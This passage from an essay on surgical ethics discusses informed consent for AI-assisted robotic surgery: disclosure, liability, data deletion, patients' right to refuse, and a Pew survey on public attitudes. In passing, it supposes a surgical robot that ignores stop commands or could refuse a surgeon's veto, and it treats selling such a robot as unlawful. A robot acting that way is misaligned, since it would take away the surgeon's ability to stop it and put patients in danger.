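Patients under anaesthetic cannot take part in a dispute between the surgeon and the robot, so they have to learn beforehand that one could happen. Jacobs says that patients must understand who, or what, is performing the operation, who is accountable if it goes wrong, and its risks and expected results. If the robot might make unorthodox moves, they should also know whether the surgeon can always stop it, any actions it may finish before stopping, and whether claims that it gets better results come from randomised trials or routine records.

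In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) discuss an invented patient, Ms A, who has severe swelling after breast cancer treatment. Her surgeon recommends that an AI-assisted robot collect tissue from her abdomen for a transplant. She worries about a machine operating on her at certain points, even though the surgeon will stay in the room. Chappell and Teven say that the surgeon should tell her when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon will do during them, and should admit to not knowing exactly how the AI reaches its decisions. They doubt that true informed consent is possible for a procedure without enough clinical experience behind it, and suggest that an ethics board may need to review each case.

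Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that surgeons may be liable if they conceal the risks of using a robot or their own level of skill with it. A surgeon who mostly watches the robot might also have to tell patients when he or she last performed the operation by hand, because patients may be relying on the surgeon to take over.

Consent also covers the patient's data. Hodson thought patients could ask for their data to be deleted, but that may be hard to do. According to Chappell and Teven, American hospitals must remove identifying details before storing patient information in an AI company's database, and the company then owns the data. If nobody can tell which recording came from which patient, the company may be unable to delete one patient's recording on request. Deleting the recording also would not remove what a robot had already learned from it.

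### Could the patient choose who prevails?

A patient can refuse the robot. Chappell and Teven argue that the surgeon should respect that refusal even if robots get better results, and should send the patient to a colleague if necessary. This right could become hard to use if Hodson is correct about training, because there may be no colleague left who does the operation well. Hospitals that reserve some operations for human surgeons would therefore protect patients' choice as well as surgeons' skills.

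A patient who trusts the robot more than the surgeon has fewer options. Article 14 applies to the manufacturer whatever the patient wants, so a patient's signed consent would not make it lawful to sell a robot that ignores stop commands. Nor could a surgeon responsibly promise to do nothing while an artery bled. The patient could still approve the robot's unorthodox technique in advance and ask the surgeon not to stop the robot merely because the technique is unfamiliar. That would settle many disputes about technique and leave the surgeon free to act on a new danger.

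Patients are also the best judges of how bad an injury would be for them. In the earlier calculations, a surgeon's veto was worthwhile when the harm from a bad move was more than about 11 times the benefit from a good one. A singer having thyroid surgery might consider damage to the nerve that controls the vocal cords hundreds of times worse than a longer operation, while another patient might mostly want to spend less time under anaesthetic. The surgical team could ask about these preferences beforehand and use them to decide when the robot has to wait for approval.

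Many people seem unwilling to let a robot operate on them by itself. In *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care* (2023), the Pew Research Center reported a survey of 11,004 American adults, of whom 40% said they would want an AI-driven robot used in their own surgery and 59% said they would not. By comparison, 65% would want AI used to screen them for skin cancer. People may be more cautious about surgery because a mistaken cut may be permanent, whereas a scan can be checked for mistakes.

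The survey dates from December 2022, before the recent experiments with learned policies, and opinions may have changed since. Respondents said whether they wanted such a robot, not whether a surgeon should be able to stop it. Some of the 59% might accept a robot that a surgeon could always stop, and some of the 40% might change their minds about one that could refuse. Researchers could test this by describing the same robot to everyone and varying only who has the final say.
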